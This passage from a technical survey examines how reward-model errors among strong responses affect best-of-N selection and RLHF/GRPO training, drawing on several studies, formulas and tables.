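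If accuracy falls only because strong responses are close in quality, it should be the same on strong pairs and on weak pairs that are equally close. If it is lower on the strong pairs, the next step would be to add more strong pairs to the training data. If the difference then disappeared, the likely cause would be a shortage of such examples. If the difference remained but was smaller for more capable reward models, the models' limited skill would be the better explanation.

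No published study appears to have done all of this. Zhou and colleagues came closest. They used problems with objective answers and varied the strength of the writer, but their judges assessed solutions one at a time.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) trained policies directly on pairs of equally scored responses, without a reward model, so its results don't measure reward model accuracy. It used one set of 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high score and another 2,000 in which both had the same low score. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, a Llama policy won 6.3% of comparisons after training on the high-scoring pairs and 7.6% after training on the low-scoring ones. For a Mistral policy, the order was reversed, at 2.4% and 1.9%. Differences this small could easily be chance.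 Because the two responses in each pair had equal scores, there was also no clear winner for a reward model to identify.

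## How much do these errors cost when picking the best of many responses?

Most wrong choices between two strong responses reduce quality only slightly, because the responses are nearly equally good. These small losses add up, though, and in a simple statistical model, a reward model that picks the better response in 67% of random pairs achieves only half the gain of perfect selection. Sampling more responses usually still helps, but it makes the chosen response worse if the responses with the very highest scores tend to be bad ones that the reward model overrates.

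### Error rate and loss

When a reward model picks the wrong candidate, the loss is the difference in quality between the best candidate and the one chosen, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this difference. Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick would average about 0.74. Confusing the last three changes the quality of the chosen response by at most 0.02, while missing the first lowers it by at least 0.20.

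Here is how two invented reward models might rank these candidates.

| | Ranking, highest score first | Pairs in the right order | Quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90, 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.69, 0.68 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0.70 |

Model 1 makes the best possible choice even though it is no more accurate than guessing, while Model 2 makes only one mistake but does worse than a random pick.

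The closest pairs produce the most errors but not the largest losses. Suppose two responses differ in true quality by d Bradley-Terry units, and the reward model picks the worse one as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The average loss is then d / (1 + exp(d)).

| True gap | Chance of a wrong choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 |

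The average loss is largest at a gap of about 1.3. In the egg example, the average loss is small for the two excellent recipes (a gap of 0.2), even though the reward model picks the wrong one almost half the time. It is three times as large for the full recipe and the one without iced water (a gap of 1).

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the very large errors in *Beyond Binary Preferences* do no more harm here than misranking the same responses by a small margin. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that in training, some wrong rankings do no harm or even help.

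### What a noisy score gains

Suppose again that the quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise. The average gain from best-of-N over a random pick is then

gain = correlation between score and quality × expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve

To see why, we can rescale the scores so that they also have a standard deviation of 1. High scores are partly due to noise, so a response that scores 2 above average is on average only 2 × correlation above average in quality. The winner's average score is the expected maximum of N draws, and multiplying it by the correlation gives the winner's expected quality.

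| Candidates | Gain with perfect selection | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the reward model needs 16 candidates to do about as well as a perfect selector with three, and 64 to match a perfect selector with five. Noise in its scores cancels the benefit of most of the samples, but adding candidates never lowers the average quality of the response it picks. These results already include its mistakes among the best responses, where it judged only 57% of pairs from the top tenth correctly in the previous section's calculation.

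In this model, recovery, the share of the possible gain that a selector achieves, equals the correlation, whatever the number of candidates. Recovery falls when a policy's responses become more alike, but so does the possible gain. If quality varies half as much and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.28. The reward model then makes more errors, but with 16 candidates, the quality gap between perfect selection and the reward model's pick still shrinks from 0.88 to 0.64.

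With a scorer that only accepts or rejects responses, accuracy stops improving much sooner. Under a formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), best-of-N accuracy with such a scorer levels off at the share of accepted responses that are correct. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, and the scorer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% with one candidate to 81% with four, and can never exceed 82%. Once at least one candidate is almost certain to be accepted, more candidates add almost nothing, because the scorer can't distinguish between those it accepts.

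### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured recovery on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena for GPT-5, a general language model used as a judge rather than a reward model trained to output a score. Each prompt had four responses from large Llama models. Two came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 graded each response separately on a scale of 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with the dataset's quality scores, which range from 0 to 1.

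The correlation between GPT-5's grades and the quality scores was 0.47 across all responses, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. As in Landesberg's 24-prompt trial, the overall correlation is higher because it includes differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variation in quality. GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice, and its recovery was 21.0%.

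Figures from a related experiment in the paper imply an average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, of about 0.76 for a random pick, 0.78 for GPT-5's pick and 0.85 for the best response. GPT-5 therefore missed most of the available gain, but its picks were only about 0.07 worse than the best response on average. The true gap may be smaller, because the quality scores are imperfect and the top-scoring response probably leads partly by luck, which no judge could predict.

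Ties explain much of the low recovery. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, and it gave the same grade to 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. The quality scores tied on only 16.1%. When GPT-5's grades did differ, the better response got the higher grade 67.6% of the time.

The number of grades is probably not the main problem, because rounding a continuous score to 20 levels in a simulation lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Instead, GPT-5 seems to have given most good responses the same few grades. Trained reward models usually output much finer scores, so this part of the result may not apply to them.

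GPT-5 was much better at avoiding serious mistakes. The dataset also included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. When GPT-5 compared these with ordinary responses, it ranked the ordinary response higher in 98.2% of the pairs it didn't tie. Adding the unhelpful responses to the test raised recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four.

Landesberg repeated the main test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

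| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the correlation for every judge, as the bell-curve model predicts. It varies so much between judges that GPT-5's 21.0% isn't representative of language-model judges in general. Recovery also depends on the candidates. It was 86.7% on a sample from *RewardBench 2*, where most candidates are wrong, but 31.8% on a set of mathematics problems.

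In another of Landesberg's experiments, the judge gave a 95% confidence interval with each grade. Prompts with wider intervals had slightly more wrong picks (a correlation of 0.08), but the wrong picks on those prompts led to considerably larger losses (a correlation of 0.34). The average loss was 3.6 times as high for the 20% of prompts with the widest intervals as for the 20% with the narrowest.

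### Comparing the responses directly

Landesberg also tested whether GPT-5 chose better when it saw two responses side by side, using 7,000 pairs and allowing ties.

| Method | Ties | Accuracy when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same grade when grading them separately, although one had a higher quality score. When comparing them directly, it picked the higher-scoring response 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that its grades didn't reflect. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the gap in quality was small to 94.1% where it was large, so most of its mistakes probably lost little quality. The pairs included 500 with an unhelpful response, which made the recovery figures higher than they would be on similar responses alone.

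Direct comparison did worse than separate grading in a stricter test with four candidates. The judge compared every candidate with every other, which takes six comparisons per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with separate grades to 12.3% with comparisons, on 100 prompts. GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6%, on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and GPT-5's separate grades had achieved only 21.0% in the main test, so the 40 prompts are very unlikely to be representative. Still, the results suggest that a judge that is better at choosing between two responses may not be better at choosing among four.

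### Why the highest scores matter most

The bell-curve model implies that more candidates always help. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when this is true. Let u be a response's rank, meaning the share of the policy's responses to the prompt that score lower, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. Then

average quality of the pick = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

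The winner ranks below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. The derivative, N · u^(N−1), is the probability density of the winner's rank, and it sets how much each rank contributes to the average. All ranks count equally when there is one candidate, and the weight shifts toward the highest ranks as N grows.

| Candidates | Chance that the pick comes from the top 1% of scores |
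|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

An ordinary accuracy test includes few comparisons involving the top 1% of responses. Only about 2% of random pairs include one, so a reward model could get all of those pairs wrong and lose just 2 percentage points of accuracy. When choosing among 64 candidates, almost half its picks would come from the part of the ranking where it fails.

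Adding candidates can lower the quality of the pick only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that a higher score goes with lower quality. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the quality of the pick also has a single peak as N increases. Developers can then stop at the first N where adding another candidate doesn't improve the pick.

### How different kinds of error behave

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors and on which responses it makes them. In a simple example, half of a policy's responses are right (quality 1), half are wrong (quality 0), and each response's score is its quality plus an error. The table shows the chance that a response is right, given its score, for four kinds of error.

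| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Bell curve, twice as wide for wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 52% | Nearly 0% |

A wrong response needs an error larger by 1 to reach the same score as a right one. With bell-curve errors, this extra 1 becomes less and less likely as the score rises, so a very high score almost certainly belongs to a right response. With Laplace errors, which become rarer by a constant factor for each unit of size, the odds stay at 2.7 to 1 in favor of a right response, so best-of-N accuracy rises to 73% and then levels off.

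Heavy-tailed errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. In the table, they follow a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. An error of 50 is almost as likely as an error of 49, so a score of 50 is weak evidence that a response is good. With enough candidates, the highest-scoring one is no better than one picked at random. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of candidates in this example is 11.

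In the last column, wrong responses get more variable scores than right ones, so they take nearly all the highest scores. As N grows, best-of-N eventually does worse than random choice, even though each error is drawn from a normal distribution. This could happen if a reward model scores right responses consistently but occasionally badly overrates a confident, wrong one.

Gui and colleagues also simulated selection from up to 512 candidates. In one case, the scores were noisier for worse responses, had a correlation of 0.8 with quality, and put about 83% of pairs in the right order. The average quality of the selected response still peaked at 32 candidates, then fell by 0.6 standard deviations by 512. With one kind of heavy-tailed error, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

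Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had earlier proved similar results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a selector that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. They allowed quality to have no upper limit. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of unselected responses. With light-tailed, independent errors, average quality instead rises without limit.

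Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that its errors are light-tailed too. Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes bell-shaped errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses that the model overrates by chance.

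### How often more candidates make things worse

Gui and colleagues found few such failures in practice. They tested 13 reward models on the *PPE* data, which has 32 responses to each prompt and covers five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were correct more often than the average response. All six exceptions were in programming.

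Accuracy with Eurus-7B, one of the six, peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others (Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B), accuracy was highest for a random pick, and choosing from 32 candidates lowered it by 8 to 17 points.

The wrong programs that scored highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid code. In *PPE*'s programming problems, the longer answers are usually the wrong ones, so a preference for length could explain part of the failure. The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The programs Eurus scored highest were better than average when Llama 3 wrote them and worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

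The six reward models that failed at the top of their rankings also had poor pairwise accuracy on programming, between 39% and 54%. In theory, a reward model with high pairwise accuracy could fail there too. Low accuracy was almost as good as Gui and colleagues' own measure of the highest scores at predicting where using fewer candidates would help. But the data include only 32 responses per prompt, so they can't show problems that would appear only with hundreds of candidates.

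The same team also generated 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics problems and scored them with four newer reward models. No reward model showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as the number of candidates grew when it was given both question and answer. The only clear decline occurred when a reward model was given just the answer, presented as if the user had written it. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and fell by 6 points by 256. The unfamiliar format may have caused this decline, because there was no clear decline when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format stayed in place.

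Failures also occur outside programming. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an OpenAssistant reward model to choose among answers from a small Llama model.

| Test | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

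Accuracy on GSM8K showed no clear decline with up to 256 candidates when Gui and colleagues used newer reward models, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to responses unlike those the reward model scores reliably. Subtracting a penalty for such responses from the reward model's scores kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 candidates, which supports their explanation. On BigBench-Hard, choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1% accuracy, so using the reward model's scores made the choices worse there.

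All these tests use problems with right and wrong answers. They show that a reward model can rank bad responses highest, but they don't measure how much quality is lost when every candidate is good. That loss can't exceed the difference in quality between the best and worst candidates.

### Choosing the number of candidates

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N is close to the best possible method if developers choose N well. They measure win rate, which is how often the pick beats an ordinary response from the same policy, and compare it with the win rate of some better policy. Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

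N × e × log(1/e) + (a term that shrinks as N grows)

where e is the reward model's error rate on random pairs. The first term reflects the growing risk of picking a response that the reward model overrates. The second reflects the chance that a small set of candidates contains nothing as good as the better policy would write. With the best N, no method that relies only on sampling and scoring can have a much better worst-case guarantee.

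The guarantee has little practical use for open-ended writing because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors. If we ignore the constant, a 30% error rate with just three candidates makes the first term exceed 1, the largest possible shortfall in win rate. Win rate also counts a slightly worse pick and a disastrous one as the same loss. Sriraman and Block show that a low pairwise error rate doesn't guarantee a small loss in average quality.

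They also propose avoiding a decline by picking at random from a fixed top share of the candidates. If the share is one sixteenth, a developer with 64 candidates would choose at random among the top four. Sampling more candidates then doesn't push the choice further into the extreme scores. But the method also gives up the gains possible at those scores with a reliable reward model.

When a policy writes mostly strong responses, the main risk of sampling more is that the reward model will pick one of the occasional bad ones. Suppose 2% of the policy's responses contain a serious error. A set of 16 responses includes at least one of these 28% of the time, and a set of 256 does more than 99% of the time. If the reward model reliably gives them low scores, it won't pick them, and its mistakes among the good responses only make the extra samples less useful. But if it gives responses with that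 kind of error its highest scores, a larger set makes a bad pick almost certain, even if the reward model ranks every other pair correctly.

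## Does accuracy among the best responses matter for training?

Accuracy among the best responses matters little at the start of RLHF but a lot later. While a policy still produces many poor responses, it improves as long as the reward model scores them below better ones. Once most of its responses are good, the policy learns from differences among the highest scores. At that stage, quality suffers little if the reward model misranks two nearly equal responses, but giving top scores to bad responses can ruin the policy.

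Researchers disagree on this question. Meta's Llama 2 team, whose reward models were only about 55% accurate on the pairs closest in quality, argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. The team reported no experiment testing this. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues argue that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-quality responses, and that a reward model can guide training well even if it ranks only those correctly.

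### How the penalty favors the highest scores

The argument in *Chasing the Tail* starts from the penalty that RLHF subtracts from the score. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one:

KL divergence = average of log(p(response) / p₀(response)) over the trained policy's responses

Here p and p₀ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting policy give to a response. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If training doubled the probability of half the responses and eliminated the rest, it would be log 2, or about 0.69. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

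average score − β × KL divergence

The solution has a known form:

p(response) = p₀(response) × exp(score / β) / constant

Because of the exponential, small differences in score can have large effects when β is small. If one response scores 0.05 higher than another, training raises its probability relative to the other by 5% if β is 1, by 65% if β is 0.1, and by a factor of 148 if β is 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues then measure a response's quality by the share of the starting policy's responses that it beats, so quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model's scores have the same even spread, but the order may be wrong. If q(u) is the true quality of responses that score u, the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

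win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1))

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The KL divergence depends only on β, because every reward model's scores have the same spread. It is 0.04 when β is 1, 1.3 when β is 0.1 and 3.6 when β is 0.01. The last figure is about the same as for best-of-N with 100 candidates.

The table shows the formula's results for five reward models. The first four have types of error that Zhang and colleagues analyze, and the fifth is an extra case for comparison.

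| Reward model's error | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate, β = 1 | Win rate, β = 0.1 | Win rate, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Top 10% in reverse order | 99% | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Top 50% in reverse order | 75% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Bottom 90% in reverse order | 19% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Worst 1% scored above all others | 98% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

When β is 1, training barely changes the policy, and errors among the bottom 90% of responses do the most harm, leaving it worse than before training (0.50). When β is 0.01, those errors no longer matter, because almost all of the policy's responses come from the top 10% of scores. At this β, pairwise accuracy predicts the policy's quality very poorly. A reward model that orders only 19% of pairs correctly produces a nearly perfect policy, while one that orders 98% correctly produces one worse than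 the starting policy.

The second row shows that mistakes confined to the best responses do limited harm. As β shrinks further, the win rate falls towards 0.90 but no lower, because the responses that the reward model ranks first are really at the 90th percentile. If the top 10% of responses are all about equally good, reversing their order barely lowers quality, even though the win rate falls. Reversing the top 50% would also barely lower quality for a policy that writes mostly good responses.

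The harm is much greater in the last row. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about the "high-reward region" applies to both kinds of error, but only the second kind gives bad responses high rewards.

The theorem assumes that the score is a fixed function of true quality, so it doesn't cover random errors, which can give equally good responses different scores. If each score is quality plus an error that is independent of quality, exp(score/β) equals exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β). The second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so the trained policy's responses are exactly as good as they would be with a perfect reward model and the same β.

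The policy pays for the errors by moving further from its starting point, towards responses that the reward model happens to overrate. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, a reward model whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality needs four times the KL divergence to achieve the same gain as a perfect one. (Heavy-tailed errors can wipe out the gain altogether, as they can in best-of-N.)

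### Accurate scores that barely differ

The theorem describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers stop after a limited number of steps, so speed matters too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer.

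Each update depends on how far a response's score is from the average score. If all the scores are close together, the updates are tiny, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that kept responses in the right order but narrowed the gaps between their scores. The table shows some of the results, with all scores on a common scale.

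| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models did better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers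 designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

High variance isn't enough if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most but not the true reward, because the model was inaccurate. The advantage of high variance is also temporary, because with longer training the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may start to fall.

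The same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another, because the variance of its scores depends on the policy's responses. When a policy improves until its responses are all good, their scores become similar and learning slows down. This does no harm if the responses are equally good, but if some are better in ways that the scores barely reflect, the policy stops improving too early.

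### Errors that don't matter, and errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* examines which wrong rankings harm a policy's training. In a simplified model of training, the push towards a response is its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. Training therefore pushes down a response that scores below average, and exactly how low it scores usually doesn't matter. Wrong scores for responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

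Some reward model errors help training. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre response was initially much more likely than the best one, the policy learned to write the mediocre response and kept writing it for a long time. When the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy learned to write the best one directly.

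A similar effect occurred in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half marks for satisfying only one could lead the model to learn to satisfy only the easy one.

They use these results to define a harm-aware version of accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's current average. Suppose a policy writes only the three good egg recipes from the first section, with an average score of 5.7. Ranking "Boil it for two minutes" above "Boil it until it's done" would no longer count as an error, because both score below 1. Ranking the recipe without iced water above the complete one would still count if both scored above 5.7. As the policy's average score rises, fewer mistakes among poor responses count, so the measure depends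 more on comparisons between strong ones.

The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy led to better policies. But harm-aware accuracy is still a weak guide, because its correlations with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings. The predictions were much worse when accuracy was measured on *RewardBench 2* instead of on the training prompts.

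### How GRPO magnifies small differences

A common training method removes the slowdown that bunched scores would otherwise cause. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and its variants have become standard in training language models, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the reward model scores them. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for each one:

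advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Here are three groups of four.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.90, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.28 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.007 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

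The first two groups have the same advantages, although the score differences are 40 times as large in the first. Only an exact tie produces no update, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes for groups in which every answer is correct and gets the same reward. If seven of eight responses have the same score and the eighth is one grade higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that one correct answer among seven wrong ones gets the same advantage.

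*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with a group of two responses, GRPO uses only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The size of the difference has no effect, as in pairwise accuracy.

The division also weakens the KL penalty for prompts with bunched scores, because it widens the gaps between those scores. For the second group in the table, dividing by 0.007 has roughly the same effect as dividing β by 141. This brings training closer to the conditions in the right-hand column of the win-rate table, where the order of the top scores matters most.

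### Does GRPO train on noise when every response is good?

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a group of responses counts relative to other groups. It doesn't make the scores within the group noisier, because it scales real differences and errors equally. Suppose scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. On one prompt, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, so errors make up about 1% of the variance in scores. On another, where every response is good, true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so errors make up 80%. Measured by squared advantages, the second prompt has about 1% as much influence as the first without the division, and equal influence with it.

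Random errors push the policy in different directions on different prompts, so they partly cancel out and mainly waste training. A consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses, doesn't cancel out, and GRPO gives that bias full weight on every prompt where it determines the ranking.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in training for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. As the policy improved, a language-model judge's scores bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. For one prompt, they had the judge score the same responses several times. The scores varied about as much between repeats as between responses, so most of the apparent differences could have been noise. GRPO training left the policy's win rate on their travel benchmark unchanged at 16.4%.

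A trained reward model gives a response the same score every time, so its errors are consistent, unlike the random variation that *ArenaRL* measured. The best evidence about ordinary reward models comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which compares GRPO with and without the division on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test | With division | Without division |
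|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |

Removing the division made little difference on mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. This fits the explanation that the division does harm by magnifying errors in scores that are close together. But the experiment didn't separate out the prompts where every response was good, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from them.

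*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) shows that a small bias in the reward can do severe damage to training when every response in a group is wrong. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, minus up to 0.3 for length. When all five answers in a group were wrong, the shortest got the highest reward, and GRPO turned this small difference into a full-sized advantage. After 40 training steps, the policy wrote answers only a few words long, and its accuracy had fallen from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs.

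Without the division, accuracy stayed at 72%. Advantages in the all-wrong groups were then about a sixth of those in groups with both right and wrong answers. Yu ran this version only once, but a larger model showed the same pattern on harder problems. The outcome also depends on the bias, since the policy did not collapse when the reward favored longer wrong answers instead. A group of strong responses could have the same problem if the reward model had a harmful bias and the real differences between the responses were small.

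### Ways to limit the amplification

The simplest remedy is to remove the division. Besides the Llama results, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that in a test run with graded rewards, training without it improved faster and peaked higher. But removing it isn't always safe. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Over five runs, removing the division kept the policy from learning the format, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was zero, compared with 76% with the division.

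*Many Right Answers* analyzes the compromise of dividing scores by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. This keeps scores on a steady scale, but a group whose scores barely differ has very little influence.

Developers can also leave such groups out. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, updated the policy only on the prompts whose rewards varied most, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. This filter can fail with a learned reward model, because a strong bias can spread out the scores of equally good responses and let those prompts through. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead gives less weight to uncertain scores, and reports less exploitation of the reward model's errors and better policies.

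A different approach replaces scores with direct comparisons. In *ArenaRL*, a judge compares responses in a knockout tournament, and each response's final rank becomes its reward. The win rate on the travel benchmark was 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO. These results aren't entirely comparable, because the tournament judge also saw the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the GRPO judge saw only the final answers. *ArenaFlow* (2026) has since adopted the same kind of tournament.

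In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on win rates from pairwise comparisons. Under ordinary GRPO, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. Training on win rates greatly reduced this problem.

Ranking doesn't remove the amplification. A tournament between eight equally good responses still produces a first and a last place, with advantages of about +1.5 and −1.5. Ranking can therefore help only if the judge's comparisons are more reliable than its scores.

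### When fine differences take over

Meta's position and that of *Chasing the Tail* are compatible because they apply to different stages of training. Suppose good responses score about 6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and bad ones score 5.6 points lower, roughly as in the egg example. If half of a policy's responses are bad, 99% of groups of eight contain both kinds. The difference between good and bad then accounts for almost all the variation in scores, and a reward model that can only separate good responses from bad ones is accurate enough.

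Later, when only 1% of responses are bad, 8% of groups contain one. Without the division, those groups still supply nearly 80% of the training signal, measured by squared advantages, so clear differences matter most for much longer. With the division, they supply only 8%, and the other 92% comes from groups in which every response is good. What the policy learns from those groups depends on how well the reward model compares strong responses.

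## What makes judgments between strong responses more reliable?

The most direct evidence supports two remedies. Collecting comparisons of a policy's newest responses led to a policy that people preferred, and refining rubrics on excellent responses helped the rubrics distinguish between strong responses more often. Training on how strongly annotators prefer a response helps mainly with pairs where one response is clearly better, and the evidence on discarding close pairs is mixed. When two responses are about equally good, no remedy can identify a better one, so the reward model needs a way to report a tie.

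### Fresh comparisons from stronger policies

A weak policy rarely writes excellent responses, so a reward model trained on its output gets few examples of them. In 2022, Anthropic addressed this by training the best RLHF policy it could, having crowdworkers compare that policy's responses, adding the new comparisons to the old ones, and training a new reward model and policy. It repeated this process about once a week for five weeks. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so Anthropic showed crowdworkers responses from several versions of the policy at once.

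The policies improved, but they had also learned from about 20% more data and with better settings. To rule out these explanations, the team trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from its original language model. It trained another on about 15,000 comparisons each from the original model, best-of-N sampling and the RLHF policies. It then trained a policy with each reward model, using identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model.

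The two datasets were about the same size, so the source of the comparisons made the difference. But the team compared the policies, not the reward models' accuracy on strong pairs, and the mixture was both more varied and higher in quality. The newest comparisons also remained hard with fresh data, and accuracy on them was only the 67% mentioned earlier.

Comparisons become harder to label as the policy improves. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 batches, and the share rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply across them.

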